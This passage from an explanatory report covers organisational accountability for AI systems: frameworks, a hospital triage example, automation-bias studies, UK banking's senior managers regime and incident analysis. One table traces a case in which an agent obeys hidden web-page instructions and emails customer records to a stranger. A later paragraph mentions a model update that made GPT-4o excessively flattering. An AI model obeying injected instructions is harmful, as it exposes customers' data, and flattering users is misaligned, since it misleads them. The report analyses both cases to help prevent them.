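No published study has shown that any of the AI-specific laws in this section reduced harm. For the AI Act's high-risk duties and the new product liability rules, this is because they have not yet taken effect. Researchers might learn something about the Product Liability Directive's effect by comparing countries that adopted it on time with those that were late. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because a vendor that sells the same chatbot in Hungary and Austria is unlikely to make a safer version for Hungary alone.

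## Naming accountable people: organisational frameworks and the evidence that they work

The law can make a hospital or a software firm answerable for an AI system, but someone inside the organisation still has to check the system. Most methods for assigning that job come from older fields such as engineering, auditing and banking.

A safety team usually begins with a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, with one person's name beside each entry. A responsibility table then shows who does each task, who approves it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. Several people may do a task, but only one may approve it, so nobody can assume a colleague will make the decision.

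Larger organisations also separate control from audit. The team that runs a system manages its risks day to day, a risk department sets limits for that team, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. According to Ryan and colleagues, Thompson recommended a similar arrangement after studying organisational disasters, with separate oversight bodies and conflicting duties assigned to different people.

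A written handover between organisations can record what the developer tested, what weaknesses it knows of, what the deployer must check and whom to call. The two sides want different things from it. Norhashim writes in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion in Singapore, that developers want to limit their liability and protect trade secrets, while deployers want to avoid answering for things they cannot control. Banks have started to negotiate specific terms with developers because regulators hold them directly liable for failures, but small customers often have too little bargaining power to do the same.

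### What three frameworks require

Several bodies have combined these methods into general frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, came out the same year. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026.

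| | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Document who does what; executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Senior management assigns responsibility and authority | Divide duties among leaders, product teams, security teams and users |
| Other firms | Manage risks from outside software and data, and plan for their failure | Allocate duties among suppliers, partners and customers | Settle duties by contract; reconsider the project if gaps remain |
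| Checking | Involve assessors who did not build the system | Hold regular internal audits | Audit whether human approval of an agent's actions works |
| Outside proof | None | Independent auditors can certify the organisation | None |

NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's framework for agentic AI are all voluntary, although organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Bird & Bird, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to almost any organisation and let it decide who should own each risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore shows that a firm has a process for assigning duties, but the firm may still have assigned them to the wrong people.

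For human approval, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, because a low rate or very quick answers may mean that they are approving everything. The overrule rate is hard to interpret alone. A reviewer who overrules 3 actions out of 500 may have caught every mistake if the agent made three, but missed at least seven if it made ten. Planting known errors would show what share of mistakes the reviewer catches. IMDA also recommends automatically blocking an action when nobody is available to approve it, which protects people even if responsibilities are unclear.

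One of the framework's examples comes from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the tool is suitable and properly supervised. A risk team advises on controls, the team that built the tool watches for changes in the underlying model, and the staff who use a draft must check and approve it.

### A triage tool with five hazards

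Suppose a hospital's emergency department buys an AI triage tool. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms and measurements, and the tool rates how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The hospital lists five hazards and, for each one, looks for an owner who has both the information and the power to deal with it.

| Hazard | Owner | What the owner knows | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool underrates heart attacks that cause no chest pain | Vendor's safety lead | Test results for different groups of patients | Correct the model or withdraw it |
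| Nurses accept ratings without checking on busy nights | Head of emergency nursing | Staffing levels and results from planted test cases | Add staff or suspend the tool |
| A patient gets worse after receiving a low rating | Nurse in charge of the waiting room | Repeat measurements of pulse and blood pressure | Move the patient up the queue |
| The tool stops working | Head of hospital IT | Automatic alarms | Switch the department to paper forms |
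| An update changes how the tool rates patients | Nobody | | |

Nobody is responsible for the last hazard, even though everyone involved is doing their job. The vendor tests each update on its own records, the IT department confirms that it runs, and the nurses see one patient at a time. If the update rates elderly patients with infections slightly lower than before, nobody will compare the old and new ratings. At PwC Singapore, the team that built the tool has this job, but the hospital did not build its tool and has no such team.

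The hospital could give the job to the senior doctor who runs the emergency department. She could keep a set of records from 150 past patients who turned out to need urgent treatment, and test every new version on those records before it goes live. If an update wrongly downgraded 2% of such patients, she would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. She would also need advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version. If the vendor updates the tool over the internet without asking, naming her in the table achieves little until the hospital changes the contract.

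The University of York method, which Ryan and colleagues developed, is a more systematic way to find such gaps. A team of clinicians, engineers, lawyers and safety specialists lists everyone involved, including the AI system, along with their tasks and what each task produces. They draw a diagram of who does each task and who relies on the result. Then they review the tasks using seven prompts, similar to those engineers use to find hazards in chemical plants.

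| Prompt | What the team might find at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody compares ratings before and after an update |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The vendor and the hospital both "monitor performance", and each relies on the other |
| Misassigned | The head of IT has to approve the tool's medical accuracy |
| Overloaded | At night, one nurse rates new patients and rechecks everyone who is waiting |
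| Early, late or out of order | The vendor's notes on an update arrive after the update |
| Insufficient | The vendor tested the tool on too few elderly patients |
| Incorrect | A nurse enters a temperature in the wrong units |

Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they were building to predict complications of diabetes. They found that nobody was responsible for checking the outside software used to build it. They also noticed that many of their proposed precautions fell to the clinician, who would have to question the patient, interpret the tool's explanation and catch its errors. A tool meant to help her might therefore add to her workload.

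Colleagues and outside experts have reviewed the method, but Ryan and colleagues accept that they have yet to show that it finds and fixes real safety problems. They suggest returning to the diabetes analysis if an accident happens, to check whether it included the cause. That could take years, so a quicker test would be to give several teams the same system, with known gaps in its duties, and see whether the teams using the method find more of the gaps.

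### Does having to answer make people check?

A responsibility table sets out each person's job, but it reduces harm only if people then do their jobs better. Psychologists have tested whether people perform better when told that they will have to justify their performance.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its danger zone. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, although they knew that the gauges were always right. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group.

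Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then made some students accountable for their work in a similar simulation. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not get the same benefit. The same research group found that two-person crews made as many of these errors as individuals, so in these simulations making one person accountable for accuracy worked better than adding a second person. A hospital that holds its triage nurses accountable only for waiting times may therefore not reduce such errors.

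The evidence that accountability works is less clear for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Perhaps an experimenter's instructions add little for people whose licence already depends on their performance.

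Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The result is encouraging but weak, because each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

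### When accountability makes people defensive

Lerner and Tetlock's review of the wider research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that having to justify oneself can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think more self-critically if they learn before making up their minds that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision.

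People who know what view their audience wants tend to adopt it, which saves them the effort of thinking, while people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

A nurse who knows that her manager is proud of the hospital's new triage tool has a reason to agree with it. If the hospital questions a nurse only after a patient dies, she has a reason to defend what she did. Both nurses are accountable, but neither has much reason to look harder for the tool's mistakes. It would be better for a respected senior nurse to pick ten ratings at random each week, whether right or wrong, and ask the nurse how she reached them. The nurse would know about the reviews in advance, but not which ratings the senior nurse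 would pick.

Which group people answer to also matters. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff, notes that an agency's research department tends to value numbers while its creative department values empathy and personal judgement. If members of each must justify themselves to their own department, they may defend its way of deciding, making agreement harder. A hospital committee could have the same trouble if its doctors, nurses and finance managers each report back to their own department.

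Lerner and Tetlock's preference for judging people on how they decide, rather than on how things turn out, has an important exception. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods shared what they knew more effectively, and answering for both combined some of the benefits. Unlike forecasters, a triage nurse often doesn't find out whether she was right, because the patient moves to another ward. The hospital would have to send her the eventual diagnosis before it could fairly judge her on results.

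### Senior bankers with their names on a list

The largest real-world trial of naming accountable people is in British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere".

The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can ask whether that manager took reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

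The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published its own *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The same share of firms reported better handovers between senior staff, which is encouraging for AI developers and deployers who want to use written handovers.

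Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of regulated firms. A bigger problem is that the regulator ran the survey, and few managers will tell their regulator that its rules have failed. The PRA itself urges caution for this reason and cites a separate survey of bank employees. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, and by 2019, 66% did. This is better evidence, since junior staff have less reason to flatter their bosses, but there was no comparison group and other banking reforms were under way.

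The regulator's records are less impressive than its survey. Firms must notify the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, they sent 16 notifications about senior managers, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 senior roles. Senior bankers may behave very well, or firms may be reluctant to report them. The PRA also heard that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their references, so a manager who reports a modest lapse might end a colleague's career.

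Six months after the regime began, banks also reported more defensive behaviour and less interest in senior jobs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). In the PRA's survey, half of firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. A regulator may want this after a banking crisis, but the same reaction could be harmful in a hospital. A nurse who fears blame for underrating a patient's condition can protect herself by marking everyone urgent, so a patient with a heart attack then waits behind people with sprained wrists.

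Theory suggests that naming one party can make the others relax, and there is slight evidence of this in banking too. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, which found clear changes at the top but less evidence of change among other staff. The regime also costs a lot to run. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), the government praised the regime's effect on standards but proposed to halve the burden on firms and to remove from the law the yearly certification of about 139,000 less senior people, while keeping senior managers individually accountable.

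These evaluations give reasonable grounds to think that named managers pay more attention to their duties. None of them measured whether banks failed less often or customers lost less money, so they don't show how much harm the extra attention prevents.

### Tracing a failure back through several parties

An organisation can't correct its table of duties unless it learns which duty failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a method for learning this, based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. The method starts from the agent's immediate mistake and works back to the circumstances and design choices that made it likely.

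Suppose a company's AI agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, obeys them and emails customer records to a stranger.

| Kind of cause | What went wrong | Who could have changed it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the agent's reasoning | It treated text on a web page as an order | Model developer | The agent's written reasoning |
| Circumstances | It had access to customer records that it did not need | Company using the agent | Access settings and a log of the agent's actions |
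| Design | The surrounding software did not screen the page | Firm that built the agent | Code and test results |

An investigator who saw only the email would probably blame the agent or the employee who started it. An investigator with all three sets of evidence could also ask why nobody had restricted the agent's access. But each set may be held by a different firm, and the early warning signs may also be split between firms, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes.

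If nobody kept a record of what an agent read and did, an investigator cannot tell whether it obeyed a hidden instruction or misunderstood its user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the most useful logs contain users' private messages, and removing names does not always hide users' identities. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Giving the logs to an investigator in confidence would help with both problems, since the public rarely needs to read the raw records after a failure.

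Fear of liability gives people a reason not to keep or share evidence, because a log that explains an accident can also help someone sue. Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting American pilots report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. In return, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those mistakes. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so pilots can still be held responsible for a crash. Ryan and colleagues also favour a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame.

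AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, and the main legal reporting duties mostly cover serious harm. Yet people often notice problems that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38% of incidents. At the hospital, every wrong rating that a nurse corrects is a near miss. If she could report it with one click, the senior doctor might notice a bad update before it harmed anyone.

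Knowing whose job it is to investigate a failure helps less when nobody fully understands how the model works, because even complete records may not reveal the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had built the model and held all the evidence, but it could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

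### Owners without power

The main objection to naming an owner is that the organisation may be choosing a scapegoat. It can appoint a "responsible AI lead", give her no budget and no authority to stop a project, and blame her when something fails, which would make her a moral crumple zone. This could be worse for safety than having no owner, because everyone else would believe that somebody had dealt with the hazard.

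The usual reply is that authority must come with the duty, and this can be checked. The hospital's board could ask whether the senior doctor can refuse an update without anyone's permission, whether she sees the vendor's test results, how many hours a week she has for the job, and who covers for her when she is on holiday. If the answers are poor, the board should give her what she lacks or name someone who already has it. The British regime partly follows this logic, because it puts the duty on people senior enough to change things and requires only that they take reasonable steps.

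Moving the duty upwards also has a drawback, because senior people know less about the details. A hospital's chief executive can cancel the contract with the vendor but is unlikely to notice that the tool underrates elderly patients. Different people can monitor the tool and decide whether to keep using it, provided the link between them is strong. The doctor who monitors the ratings could have the right to suspend the tool at once, and the chief executive could decide within a day or two whether it stays off. Both would record their decisions in writing.

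The hospital cannot give the doctor power over the vendor's model, and a large vendor may refuse to change its contract, but she can still turn the tool off. She may hesitate to do so, even with good reason, if patients would then wait much longer. The hospital therefore needs enough staff to run triage without the tool.
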